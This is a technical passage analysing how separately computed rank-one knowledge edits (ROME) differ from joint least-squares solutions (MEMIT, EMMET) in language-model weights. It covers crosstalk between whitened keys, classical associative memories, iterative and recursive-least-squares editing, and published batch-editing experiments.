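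*AnyEdit++* writes a long text into a model by splitting it into segments, giving each segment its own key and value, and solving for all of them in one least-squares batch. Its theorem bounds the crosstalk at segment j by the sum, over the other segments t, of the residual's size times |k_t^T A k_j|, where A is the inverse of the covariance from pre-training text. This bound agrees with the whitened condition, but the theorem also includes the claim that the interaction is proportional to the cosine similarity of the two keys, which is false for a general A. In the first row of the table the cosine is 0 and the interaction is 1/3, and in the second row the cosine is 0.45 and the interaction is 0. The supporting experiments show that splitting at surprising tokens gives segments with less similar keys and less similar text embeddings (a mean cosine of 0.509, against 0.594 for fixed-size windows).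 Crosstalk may well be lower too, but similarity in ordinary coordinates can't establish that.

Whitening often reduces overlap, most clearly when all keys share a component. Suppose every key is the sum of a fixed vector m and independent random noise with equal variance in all d_k directions, and the noise has the same expected squared length as m. Any two such keys have a cosine of about 0.5 because they share m. The uncentred C contains m m^T, so C^(-1) shrinks the component along m, and the average overlap coefficient becomes about 1/d_k. For GPT-2 XL, the overlap would fall from 0.5 to less than 0.0002.

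*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) uses a more general argument of this kind to explain why methods such as MEMIT leave unrelated facts unchanged. It models keys as draws from a Gaussian distribution with covariance C, so an edited key and a random unrelated one are uncorrelated after whitening, and their inner product is approximately zero. Two independent Gaussian vectors in d_k dimensions have an inner product of zero on average, but for a particular pair its typical size is about √d_k, compared with a squared length of about d_k. The overlap coefficient is therefore around 1/√d_k, or 1/80 in GPT-2 XL. So even if unrelated facts were statistically independent, the sum of separate edits would not exactly equal the joint solution.

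### Crosstalk that cancels

When keys overlap, the sum of separate edits equals the joint solution only if the crosstalk from other edits sums to zero at every key. This is impossible with two facts, because the crosstalk at each key is a single nonzero vector from the one other edit.

With three facts, crosstalk can't cancel at every key either, as long as all three residuals are nonzero. If one overlap is zero and another isn't, some key receives crosstalk from exactly one edit, as before, so nothing cancels it. If all three overlaps are nonzero, the 3 × 3 matrix with the off-diagonal entries of G and zeros on the diagonal has determinant 2 G12 G13 G23, which is nonzero. The crosstalk then cancels at every key only if all three residuals are zero.

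Four facts are enough. Let all four whitened keys have length 1, with G12 = G34 = 0.4 and all other overlaps 0.2. Such keys exist and are independent, since the eigenvalues of G are 1.8, 1, 0.6 and 0.6. Let the residuals be r, r, −r and −r. The crosstalk at key 1 is

0.4 r − 0.2 r − 0.2 r = 0,

and by symmetry it is zero at the other three keys. The sum is then exactly the joint solution, although every pair of keys overlaps. A batch that moves two related landmarks from Seattle to Paris and two others from Paris to Seattle might have residuals roughly like this, if moving a landmark one way were the reverse of moving it the other way.

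The cancellation depends on the complete batch. Without the fourth edit, the crosstalk is 0.2 r at keys 1 and 2 and 0.4 r at key 3, which then receives −0.6 r instead of −r. When all whitened keys have length 1, the sum equals the joint solution only if every row of R is either zero or an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue 1. Residuals found by separate runs of gradient descent would satisfy this condition exactly only by chance. Partial cancellation is much easier to get, so large overlaps don't always lead to large errors.

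Making the residuals perpendicular doesn't prevent crosstalk between edits. The crosstalk from edit a at key b is p_ab r_a, which doesn't depend on r_b. Perpendicular residuals are also linearly independent, so the crosstalk from different edits can't cancel. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds an editing method on the idea that perpendicular residuals reduce interference. It shows that the inner product of two single-fact update matrices (the sum of the products of their matching entries) equals r_a^T r_b times a number that depends only on the keys. This correctly implies that perpendicular residuals give perpendicular updates, but such updates can still produce crosstalk.

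The two-dimensional example confirms this. If the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have residuals (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively, the two updates are [[1, −1/2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [−1/2, 1]]. Their inner product is zero, but each update adds minus half its own residual at the other edit's key.

Perpendicular residuals do keep the edits from reinforcing each other's side effects. For two ROME updates, the squared damage to the preserved keys is the squared damage from each plus the cross term 2 (r_a^T r_b) G_ab / (G_aa G_bb), which is zero when the residuals are perpendicular. Chen and colleagues compute residuals one at a time and so can't compare them. Instead, they penalize the absolute size of each residual's entries, which pushes many entries towards zero and makes two residuals less likely to be nonzero in the same positions. They report substantial gains over plain MEMIT in tests on batches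 of 2,000 facts. The penalty doesn't change the keys of a given layer, so it doesn't change any p_ij. The gains must then come from the residuals themselves, perhaps because smaller or sparser crosstalk does less harm to the fact it affects.

### Least squares needs its own comparison

When G is diagonal, MEMIT's joint update R (λI + G)^(-1) K^T C^(-1) produces the fraction G_ii/(λ + G_ii) of each edit's planned residual, the same fraction as if that edit were made alone. This follows from a formula in *MetaKE* (2026), in which a MEMIT batch produces the planned residuals multiplied by a matrix. In the notation used here, that matrix is G (λI + G)^(-1), which is diagonal whenever G is.

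Summed ROME updates therefore don't equal MEMIT's joint update even when the keys are perpendicular in whitened space. The two can match only if the crosstalk at every key j happens to equal −λ r_j / G_jj, which is the shortfall that λ creates. For example, two keys of whitened length 1 with an overlap of −0.1 and equal residuals give the same update by both methods only when λ = 0.1.

The fair comparison for MEMIT is with a sum of single-fact MEMIT updates,

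R (λI + D)^(-1) K^T C^(-1).

The earlier argument carries over with small changes. For independent keys, the joint update is the only one of the form M K^T C^(-1) with M (λI + G) = R. Putting in M = R (λI + D)^(-1) gives R plus the extra term R (λI + D)^(-1) (G − D). So the sum equals the joint update if and only if, at every key j,

Σ_(i≠j) G_ij r_i / (λ + G_ii) = 0.

This condition is again zero crosstalk, now from the shrunken edits. It holds for arbitrary residuals only if G is diagonal, as before. The four-key example still satisfies it at any λ, because its keys all have the same whitened length and λ therefore shrinks every edit equally. When the lengths differ, crosstalk that cancels for ROME may not cancel for MEMIT.

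The two updates also approximately agree for any keys when λ is much larger than the entries of G. Both (λI + G)^(-1) and (λI + D)^(-1) are then close to I/λ, so both updates are close to R K^T C^(-1) / λ. However, updates this small write almost none of the residuals. The table shows the percentage of each residual that arrives at a key, for the two nearly identical keys from the previous section (whitened length 1, overlap 0.99).

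| λ | Joint: own residual | Joint: other residual | Sum: own residual | Sum: other residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52 | 43 | 91 | 90 |
| 1 | 34 | 33 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

At λ = 100 the two methods agree to within about 1 percent, and each delivers about 1 percent of the edit.

Chen and colleagues rely on this limit to analyse a joint update of two facts as the sum of two separate ones. They argue that λ is typically 15,000, far more than 2, so the two new keys contribute a negligible amount to the matrix that MEMIT inverts. But λ should be compared with g = k^T C^(-1) k, not with the number of facts, and g is typically about d_k when C is an average. For one edit, the approximate update adds a share g/λ of the residual, while the exact update adds s = g/(λ + g). The ratio of the approximate share to the exact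 one is 1/(1 − s). The approximation therefore overstates the edit by about 1 percent when the exact update adds 1 percent of the residual, and by a factor of ten when it adds 90 percent.

GPT-J, one of the three models in Chen and colleagues' experiments, has keys with 16,384 entries. For a typical GPT-J key, the approximate update adds 109 percent of the residual and the exact one adds 52 percent, so the approximation is poor for any edit strong enough to be useful. Chen and colleagues present the two-fact analysis as a simplified setting meant to suggest a method, and they test the method separately, so their empirical results don't depend on the analysis. Treating the joint update as a sum may still be reasonable for many pairs of facts, but that would be because their keys overlap little in whitened space, not because of the size of λ.

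### The associative memories of 1972

The difference between adding separate associations and solving for them together is much older than language models. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of a key q and a datum x by adding up their outer products:

M = c Σ_p x_p q_p^T.

Multiplying M by a stored key q_r returns c ‖q_r‖² x_r, plus c times the sum of every other datum x_p weighted by the inner product of q_p and q_r. If the keys are perpendicular and equally long, setting c = 1/‖q‖² makes recall perfect. If the keys are not perpendicular, the other data also contribute to the result. Kohonen already called this "crosstalk" and noted that it can have the same sign as the stored datum or the opposite sign, as it does in the example with overlaps of −1/2. He also remarked that sparse keys, which have many zeros, are usually close enough to perpendicular. The penalty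 of Chen and colleagues makes the residuals sparse, not the keys.

The sum of separate ROME edits is a memory of this type in whitened space. It uses D^(-1) in place of the single constant c, so the keys no longer need equal lengths. It also adds the new associations to an existing matrix, whereas Kohonen started from a zero matrix.

Kohonen tested a self-associating version on a grid of 140 points with 4,000 randomly connected memory elements. Part of a stored pattern served as the key, and the program displayed every output above 5.5 as a 1 and everything else as a 0. It recovered most of each of two stored patterns, and he attributed the missing parts to the incomplete matrix. Both a threshold like this and CounterFact's scores can hide a fair amount of crosstalk.

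*A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) arrives at the same matrix from neuroscience. In its model, one group of neurons projects to another, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Each association has its own matrix, computed independently of the others, and the memory is their sum. Presenting one pattern returns its partner plus noise from all the other pairs. Anderson calculated the signal-to-noise ratio without trying to remove the noise. He assumed that the patterns were uncorrelated and had a mean of zero, and he treated the other associations as random. The zero-mean assumption rules out the kind of shared component that C suppresses in ROME.

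The pseudoinverse memory solves for all the pairs together. With the data as columns of X and the keys as columns of Q, it is the matrix X Q^+, where Q^+ is the pseudoinverse of Q. For linearly independent keys, Q^+ = (Q^T Q)^(-1) Q^T, and recall is exact however much the keys overlap. When the keys are perpendicular, Q^T Q is diagonal, its inverse only rescales each key, and the pseudoinverse memory reduces to a sum of outer products. Writing Z = C^(-1/2) K for the whitened keys shows that the two editing methods differ in the same way:

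Δ_sum = R D^(-1) Z^T C^(-1/2)

Δ_joint = R Z^+ C^(-1/2).

EMMET is thus a pseudoinverse memory for whitened keys, and the classical equality condition applies to the angles between the keys after whitening. The pseudoinverse also covers linearly dependent keys, for which Z^+ is the limit of MEMIT's (λI + G)^(-1) Z^T as λ goes to zero.

Memories of this kind are in use again in language models with linear attention, which replaces the usual attention mechanism with a matrix that the model updates at every token. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for updating this matrix, including Kohonen's additive rule and the delta rule, which first reads out what the memory holds for a key and then writes only the correction. Under both rules, the overlap between keys determines how much a write disturbs other entries. The paper's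 own rule corrects a single number, v^T S k, which measures how strongly the memory S links the key k to the value v. A write then changes another pair's number in proportion to the overlap of the keys times the overlap of the values, so that number stays the same when the values are perpendicular, even if the keys coincide.

Perpendicular residuals have a benefit that the equality condition does not account for. If edit a adds p_ab r_a at key b and r_a is perpendicular to r_b, the output vector at b is wrong, but its component along r_b is exactly right. Hartl and colleagues point out that one key can therefore hold several mutually perpendicular values, with the memory returning their sum. For two facts about one subject, such as a building's city and its architect, the ROME sum adds r1 + r2 at the shared key, while MEMIT with a small λ adds roughly half of each. The ROME sum may be the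 better edit for such a pair if the later layers can pick out whichever fact the prompt asks for, even though it violates both facts' constraints.

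## How far apart the two updates are when keys overlap

When keys overlap, the joint solution removes the crosstalk in the sum of separate edits, but it may do more damage to the preserved keys. Both the error and the damage depend on the overlap and on the residuals.

### Two overlapping facts

Let both keys have length 1 in whitened space and let their inner product there be ρ. Then D is the identity matrix and

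G = [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]].

The sum adds r1 + ρ r2 at the first key and r2 + ρ r1 at the second, while the exact joint solution adds r1 and r2. The cost of an update is its damage to the preserved keys, ‖Δ K0‖². For an update of the form M K^T C^(-1), this equals tr(M G M^T). Putting in M = R for the sum and M = R G^(-1) for the joint solution gives

sum: ‖r1‖² + ‖r2‖² + 2ρ r1^T r2

joint: (‖r1‖² + ‖r2‖² − 2ρ r1^T r2) / (1 − ρ²).

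The table gives the values of these formulas for residuals of length 1. In every row, the sum's error at each key has length ρ and the joint solution's error is zero.

| ρ | Residuals | Sum: output at key 1 | Sum: cost | Joint: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | perpendicular | r1 + 0.2 r2 | 2 | 2.08 |
| 0.2 | identical | 1.2 r1 | 2.4 | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | opposite | 0.8 r1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | perpendicular | r1 + 0.95 r2 | 2 | 20.5 |
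| 0.95 | identical | 1.95 r1 | 3.9 | 1.03 |
| 0.95 | opposite | 0.05 r1 | 0.1 | 40 |

The choice of method matters little at ρ = 0.2 but a lot at ρ = 0.95, where the residuals determine which method does less damage, as measured by the squared norm of its update. If both facts need the same change, the sum writes it almost twice, and its squared norm is nearly four times that of the joint solution. If the facts need perpendicular changes, the sum gives both keys nearly the same output, r1 + r2, while the joint solution separates them but has ten times the squared norm. If the residuals are opposite, the two separate edits almost cancel, so the sum has a small norm but writes almost nothing.

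The joint update is large when keys overlap but their residuals differ, because it has to map a small difference between keys to a much larger difference between residuals. Two whitened keys with ρ = 0.95 are 18 degrees apart, and the difference between them has length 0.32. Perpendicular unit residuals differ by a vector of length 1.41, so the update has to stretch the difference between the keys about 4.5 times. The square of 4.5 is about 20, which is nearly all of the joint update's squared norm in whitened coordinates.

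For unit residuals with cosine c, the joint solution does less damage than the sum of separate edits when c is above ρ/(2 − ρ²). This threshold rises from 0.10 at ρ = 0.2 to 0.87 at ρ = 0.95. When two facts overlap strongly, the joint solution therefore recalls both exactly with less damage only if they need nearly the same change.

The same algebra measures the distance between the two updates themselves:

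‖(Δ_sum − Δ_joint) K0‖² = (cost of the sum) + (cost of the joint solution) − 2 Σ_i ‖r_i‖² / G_ii.

For perpendicular unit residuals, this is 0.08 at ρ = 0.2 and 18.5 at ρ = 0.95.

### Shared changes and differences

The eigenvectors of G, which determine the share of each change that MEMIT delivers, also explain the pattern in the table. For two facts they are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1 + ρ, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1 − ρ. Multiplying R by these vectors splits the residuals into a shared change, (r1 + r2)/√2, and a difference, (r1 − r2)/√2. Each method acts on the two parts independently. For a part of squared length 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue g, the results are as follows.

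| Update | Share written | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of ROME edits | g | g |
| Exact joint solution | 1 | 1/g |
| MEMIT | g/(λ + g) | g/(λ + g)² |

The sum overshoots the requested change where the eigenvalue g is above 1 and undershoots it where g is below 1. The joint solution corrects both errors, so its squared norm is smaller than the sum's where g is above 1 and larger where g is below 1. At ρ = 0.95 the eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05, and the joint solution's squared norm is about a quarter of the sum's for the shared change and 400 times the sum's for the difference.

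This account applies to any number of facts whose whitened keys have length 1. For other lengths, dividing each key and its residual by the key's whitened length turns G into a matrix of cosines. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues average 1. Unless all the keys are perpendicular, some eigenvalues are above 1 and others below. If the residuals are unrelated and spread evenly over the eigenvectors, the joint update has a larger squared norm in whitened coordinates than the sum of separate edits, because the average of 1/g over the eigenvalues g exceeds 1 whenever they differ.

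MEMIT's preservation weight limits the most damaging part of the update, which is the difference between the two changes. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, MEMIT writes 95 percent of the shared change and 33 percent of the difference. For perpendicular unit residuals, each key receives 0.64 of its own residual and 0.31 of the other, so the error has length 0.47, about half the sum's error. The damage is 2.7, about a third more than the sum's but far less than the joint solution's 20.5.

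In practice the damping may be much stronger. For a typical GPT-J key, the usual λ of 15,000 is equivalent to about 0.92 (15,000/16,384) on the scale of this example. At that value, MEMIT would write 68 percent of the shared change and only 5 percent of the difference.

In *CollabEdit*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that comes close to the limit ρ = 1, where the difference has eigenvalue zero and MEMIT writes none of it. They made 5,000 edits with a MEMIT-based method, alone and then together with 5,000 conflicting edits that gave the same subjects and relations different objects. On GPT-J, adding the conflicting edits lowered the share of original edits whose object was the model's top prediction from 92 to 49 percent. This is roughly the result one would expect if the model received a mixture of both changes and ended up with either object about equally often.

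### Correcting the sum in rounds

Write E = G − D for the off-diagonal part of the overlap matrix. If the overlaps are small enough,

G^(-1) = D^(-1) − D^(-1) E D^(-1) + D^(-1) E D^(-1) E D^(-1) − …

Substituting the first term into the joint formula gives the sum of separate edits. The second term adds a ROME edit at each key j, whose residual is the negative of the crosstalk at j. These edits correct for every pair of overlapping facts but create new crosstalk, which the third term reduces.

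One can carry out this series without inverting G. Keep the keys and target values fixed, compute the residual that remains at every edited key, compute a separate ROME edit for each, add them all, and repeat. This is Jacobi iteration, a standard way of solving linear equations, applied here to M G = R:

M_new = M + (R − M G) D^(-1).

Starting from M = 0, the first round gives the sum of separate edits. Substitution shows that each round multiplies the remaining residuals on the right by I − D^(-1) G, so t rounds leave

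R (I − D^(-1) G)^t.

When G is invertible, D^(-1) G has only positive eigenvalues, and the process converges for all residuals exactly when the largest is below 2. Two facts with independent keys always meet this condition, because the largest eigenvalue is 1 plus the absolute value of their whitened cosine. In the two-fact example, the error after t rounds is ρ^t, which falls below 1 percent after 3 rounds at ρ = 0.2 and after 90 rounds at ρ = 0.95.

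With many facts, much smaller overlaps can prevent convergence. If 100 whitened keys of length 1 all have an inner product of 0.02 with one another, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. When all the facts share the same residual, the first round applies almost three times the correction needed, so the error reverses sign and nearly doubles. Each later round does the same. Scaling each round's edits by a positive factor below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue restores convergence.

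Repeating a joint MEMIT update doesn't have this problem. Each repetition multiplies the residual along each eigenvector by λ/(λ + g), which is below 1 when g is positive. Zheng and colleagues repeated the same edits on one model and found that the norm of the residual fell rapidly, to below 0.01 after 12 repetitions. By the formula, the model should learn the differences between facts with strongly overlapping keys last.

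### How the error grows with the batch

To estimate the error for a large batch, suppose that the whitened keys have equal lengths and random directions, and that the residuals also have equal lengths. Each overlap coefficient then has mean zero and variance 1/d_k. The crosstalk at one key adds up n − 1 residuals with uncorrelated weights of this size, so its expected squared length is (n − 1)/d_k times that of a residual. The relative error of the sum is therefore about

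√((n − 1)/d_k).

The joint solution has no such error, but its update is larger. Under the random model with unrelated residuals, the squared norm of the joint update is about d_k/(d_k − n − 1) times that of the sum. This follows from the standard formula for the mean of an inverse Wishart matrix (the inverse of a matrix of inner products between Gaussian vectors).

| Edits | GPT-2 XL: error of sum | GPT-2 XL: joint cost / sum cost | GPT-J: error of sum | GPT-J: joint cost / sum cost |
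| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 1.19 | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.25 | no exact solution | 0.78 | 2.57 |

If this model were right, 100 edits would hardly need a joint solution. At 1,000 edits in GPT-J, solving jointly removes a 25 percent error but does 7 percent more damage, which seems a good trade. At 10,000 edits, the crosstalk is almost as large as the intended change. The largest eigenvalue of D^(-1) G would also be near (1 + √(n/d_k))², by random matrix theory, so repeated rounds of separate edits would stop converging at about 1,100 edits in GPT-2 XL and 2,800 in GPT-J.

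Real overlaps do not follow the model. Hu and colleagues computed the coefficients among 128 CounterFact subjects in eleven language models and found distributions with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. In the first layer of GPT-J, for example, the coefficient for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky is 1.00. Hu and colleagues summarise the distributions by kurtosis, which describes their shape, but the average squared error depends on their width.

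For a given width, heavy tails leave the average squared error unchanged but concentrate it on fewer facts. They can also increase the width considerably. Suppose one pair in 1,000 has a coefficient of 0.95 and all other pairs in GPT-J behave randomly. In a batch of 1,000, the root-mean-square error rises from 0.25 to 0.98. About 37 percent of the facts have no close partner and keep an error of about 0.25, while a fact with exactly one close partner has an error of about 0.98. A batch can therefore contain many nearly perfect edits and many failures.

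A direction shared by the residuals makes no difference to the average squared error as long as the overlaps average zero, because positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. It matters once the average overlap is positive. If the overlaps have mean m and any two residuals have cosine c, the squared relative error is approximately

(n − 1)/d_k + c (n − 1)² m².

The second term makes the error grow in proportion to n, not to its square root. With m = 0.001 and c = 0.25, the error in GPT-J is 0.56 at 1,000 edits and 5.1 at 10,000. A mean this small would be hard to see in a plot of the distribution, but it is plausible. C comes from all tokens of ordinary text, while edited keys come only from the last tokens of subjects, so whitening with C needn't remove a component that subject keys share. Edits towards the same object, or of the same kind, may well have residuals in common too.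 The joint solution helps most in that case, because the shared change lies along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue, where exact recall takes a smaller update than the sum.

### Experiments that add separately computed edits

No published experiment appears to compare the sum of rank-one ROME edits, each computed on the unedited model, with EMMET or MEMIT on the same keys and residuals. The comparison would take little extra work because both updates use the same K, R and C. After computing these for one method, a researcher would only have to replace G^(-1) with D^(-1) and score the model again.

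The closest experiments add together blocks of edits. Each block is solved jointly for its own facts but ignores the facts in the other blocks. With ten blocks of 500, 4,500 of the 4,999 other edits can still cause uncorrected crosstalk at a given key.

Zheng and colleagues studied how organisations could combine their edits without revealing them. They computed ten MEMIT updates from the same model, each containing 500 CounterFact edits, and merged them in several ways, including their average and their sum multiplied by a constant. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) ran a similar test with AlphaEdit, which confines each update to directions in which the preserved keys have little component, and also tried the plain sum.

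| Model and editor | Update | Edit success | Neighbourhood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | joint | 99.26 | 57.20 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | scaled sum | 73.26 | 50.24 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | average | 54.68 | 78.04 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | joint | 89.66 | 65.08 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | scaled sum | 61.66 | 66.84 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | average | 33.06 | 76.90 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | joint | 97.08 | 64.43 |
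| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | plain sum | 51.17 | 51.07 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | half the sum | 55.16 | 54.98 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | average | 31.23 | 77.16 |

The averages are too small, since they shrink every block's change to a tenth. The plain AlphaEdit sum seems to be too large. It scores 51 on both standard CounterFact measures, and a model with a random preference between the old and new objects would score about 50. This suggests that the update was large enough to destroy the model's preferences. The eigenvector account explains why none of the constant factors Sugawara and Okada tested fixed the sum. A factor small enough for changes that many blocks share is too small for a change that only one block makes.

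The individual blocks are not at fault, because the same block updates give good results when combined correctly. If Δ_b is the MEMIT update for block b and K_b holds its keys, then

Δ_joint = Σ_b Δ_b (λC + K_b K_b^T) (λC + K K^T)^(-1).

The identity holds because the first bracket cancels the inverse inside Δ_b, leaving R_b K_b^T, and these products sum to R K^T. Zheng and colleagues derived the identity and used it to merge the ten updates, which raised edit success to 99.06 on GPT-J and 89.70 on GPT-2 XL. The identity also holds when each block contains one fact, so it can be used to turn separate single-fact MEMIT edits into the joint update.

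Zheng and colleagues argue that the plain sum is nearly exact for small batches because K K^T is then negligible beside C. As evidence, they report that for 100 edits the norm of K K^T is about 0.0001 percent of the norm of C. This comparison is misleading, because the norm of C mostly reflects the directions in which ordinary keys are longest. If C is diagonal with entries 1,000,000 and 1, the key k = (0, 1) gives the same ratio of norms, yet k k^T is as large as C in the direction of k. The norm of K K^T grows at most in proportion to the number of edits, so for 5,000 edits it would be at most about 0.005 percent of the norm of C. Yet in their own results, the scaled sum falls 26 points short of the joint edit on GPT-J. The constant scaling factor might explain some of that gap by weakening the edits, but weakening alone should have raised the neighbourhood score, which fell by 7 points.

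Both experiments spread their edits over several layers, where a change in one layer alters the keys in the next. Sugawara and Okada's results give a rough estimate of how much this matters. They adapted the block identity to AlphaEdit, for which it is exact only if the keys don't change between blocks. With five layers, edit success was 94.67, 2.4 points below the joint edit. With a single layer, the gap was within 0.1 points. Changes in the keys therefore probably explain only a small part of the plain sum's 46-point shortfall. However, the AlphaEdit result doesn't test the whitened overlaps, because AlphaEdit's update depends on the ordinary inner products of the projected keys, by the same algebra that links MEMIT to EMMET. The estimates for random whitened keys therefore don't apply to it.

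Adding separately computed updates can work tolerably well when a method is trained to produce updates that will be added. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) describes MEND, which uses a trained network to turn the gradient for each fact into a weight change, then adds the changes to edit several facts at once. When MEND made 125 edits at once on zsRE questions, 67 percent succeeded, compared with 11 percent for a competing method. MEND was trained with the same number of simultaneous edits as in the test, so its network could learn to make changes that interfere less with one another.

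## Edits made one after another

In the sum of separate edits, every edit starts from the unedited weights W0. In practice, facts tend to arrive over time, and an editor usually starts each edit from the weights that the previous edit left. This sequential editing gives a different matrix from the sum, because each edit corrects only the error that earlier edits have left at its key. It also differs from the joint solution, because nothing prevents later edits from disturbing earlier facts. An editor that keeps a running record of the edited keys can reproduce the joint MEMIT solution exactly.

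The derivations below keep the keys, the target values and C fixed.

### One pass of ROME

Let Δ_t be the total change after t edits. Edit t has to supply whatever is still missing at its key, which is v_t − (W0 + Δ_(t−1)) k_t = r_t − Δ_(t−1) k_t. The ROME formula then gives

Δ_t = Δ_(t−1) + (r_t − Δ_(t−1) k_t) k_t^T C^(-1) / G_tt.

Each step adds a column vector times k_t^T C^(-1), so the total after n edits again has the form M K^T C^(-1). With m_t for column t of M, the step formula becomes

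m_1 G_1t + m_2 G_2t + … + m_t G_tt = r_t.

Written for all n facts at once, this is M U = R, where U has the diagonal of G and the entries above it, and zeros below. Hence

Δ_seq = R U^(-1) K^T C^(-1).

The sum has D^(-1) in the middle, and the exact joint solution has G^(-1). The sequence of edits solves M U = R in one pass from left to right. U always has an inverse because its diagonal entries are positive. Sequential ROME therefore gives a result even for two facts about the same subject, in which case the second replaces the first.

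The final output at key j is r_j plus crosstalk from the later edits only. Each later edit i adds p_ij times the residual that was still missing at key i just before that edit. The last fact is therefore exact, and all n − 1 later edits can disturb the first.

For two facts whose whitened keys have length 1 and overlap ρ, editing fact 1 first leaves a residual of r2 − ρ r1 at key 2. Editing fact 2 then changes the total update at key 1 from r1 to (1 − ρ²) r1 + ρ r2. The table shows both editing orders for ρ = 0.95 and perpendicular initial residuals r1 and r2 of length 1.

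| Update | Output at key 1 | Output at key 2 | Damage to preserved keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of separate edits | r1 + 0.95 r2 | r2 + 0.95 r1 | 2 |
| Fact 1, then fact 2 | 0.10 r1 + 0.95 r2 | r2 | 1.10 |
| Fact 2, then fact 1 | r1 | 0.10 r2 + 0.95 r1 | 1.10 |
| Exact joint solution | r1 | r2 | 20.5 |

With this much overlap, the second edit almost erases the first. If both facts need the same change r, one pass gives the first key 1.05 r, close to the r it needs, while the sum gives it 1.95 r. If they need opposite changes, the first key ends up with −0.85 r1 instead of r1.

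The damage stays low because, in whitened space, a ROME step replaces the update's action along key t and leaves its action in every perpendicular direction unchanged. Each edit therefore raises the squared damage by at most ‖r_t‖²/G_tt, and the total can't exceed the sum of the squared damages that the n edits would do separately.

The drawback of making edits one after another is that later edits partly erase earlier ones. Under the random-key model of the previous section, each later edit removes on average 1/d_k of what remains of an earlier edit. After 10,000 later edits, an average of 21 percent of the original residual would survive in GPT-2 XL and 54 percent in GPT-J.

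### Repeated passes

The matrices that satisfy Δ k_t = r_t form a flat set, and a ROME step moves to the nearest point of that set, with distance measured in whitened space. Kaczmarz's method solves linear equations in this way, by projecting onto one of them at a time. If some Δ satisfies all the constraints, repeated passes over the facts converge to the solution nearest the starting point. When the starting point is Δ = 0, this is EMMET's solution, the exact one that does the least damage.

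In the two-fact example, every pass after the first multiplies the error at key 1 by ρ². For perpendicular residuals of length 1, the error falls below 1 percent after 2 passes at ρ = 0.2 and 49 passes at ρ = 0.95. The Jacobi iteration, which computes all corrections in a round from the same weights, takes 3 rounds at ρ = 0.2 and 90 at ρ = 0.95.

Kaczmarz's method also can't diverge on a consistent set of facts, since a projection never increases the distance to a solution. Jacobi iteration diverged in the example of 100 keys that all overlap by 0.02 and need the same residual r. In that example, one sequential pass produces 1.85 r at the first key, about 1.23 r at the fiftieth and exactly r at the last, and later passes shrink these errors. If the facts contradict each other, the weights keep changing however many passes are made, and each pass ends with the last fact exact.

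### Adding each key to the matrix

A second pass requires the editor to have kept the old facts. Recursive least squares needs only one matrix that summarises them. After t facts, the joint MEMIT update is

Δ_t = B_t A_t^(-1), with A_t = λC + Σ_(i≤t) k_i k_i^T and B_t = Σ_(i≤t) r_i k_i^T.

A new fact adds k_t k_t^T to A and r_t k_t^T to B. Therefore

Δ_t A_t = Δ_(t−1) A_(t−1) + r_t k_t^T = Δ_(t−1) A_t + (r_t − Δ_(t−1) k_t) k_t^T,

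and multiplying by A_t^(-1) on the right gives

Δ_t = Δ_(t−1) + (r_t − Δ_(t−1) k_t) k_t^T A_t^(-1).

This is sequential MEMIT with one change. Ordinary MEMIT would use (λC + k_t k_t^T)^(-1) here, so its matrix includes only the current key, whereas A_t also includes all the earlier ones. The earlier edited keys are therefore among the keys to preserve. When λ is close to zero and the keys are independent, the second edit in the two-fact example writes r2 − ρ r1 along the part of key 2 that is perpendicular to key 1, so the output for key 1 stays the same.

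Since A_t and B_t are plain sums, the final weights don't depend on the order of the edits. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse without a new inversion:

A_t^(-1) = A_(t−1)^(-1) − A_(t−1)^(-1) k_t k_t^T A_(t−1)^(-1) / (1 + k_t^T A_(t−1)^(-1) k_t).

The storage doesn't grow with the number of edits. For Llama-3-8B, whose keys have 14,336 entries, Liu and colleagues estimate that each edited layer needs about 0.8 GB for the inverse and 0.2 GB for a copy of W0.

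### Two editors with the same recursion

In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built an editor called RLSEdit on this recursion. RLSEdit minimizes the sum of the squared errors on all facts so far, a penalty on changes to the preserved keys' outputs, and a penalty on the size of the weight change. If the outputs to preserve are the ones W0 gives, only the starting matrix changes, from λC to λC + νI, where ν is the weight on the last penalty. If ν is also 0, RLSEdit computes the joint MEMIT solution.

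The best value of ν depended on the model. On Llama-3-8B, setting ν to zero lowered the efficacy score after 10,000 edits from 89.94 to 87.0, but Qwen2.5-7B did best without the penalty.

Later in 2026, Liu and colleagues derived what they call the batch-equivalent update. For MEMIT, it is the recursion above with an additional weight on the new facts. They also give versions for EMMET and AlphaEdit. The EMMET version keeps the added diagonal of 0.1, which the identity linking EMMET to MEMIT turns into a preservation weight.

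AlphaEdit already stores past keys, so whether it differs from the recursion depends on its residual. Liu and colleagues classify it as "history-regularized" and write the rule for such methods as

Δ_t = Δ_(t−1) + r_t k_t^T A_t^(-1),

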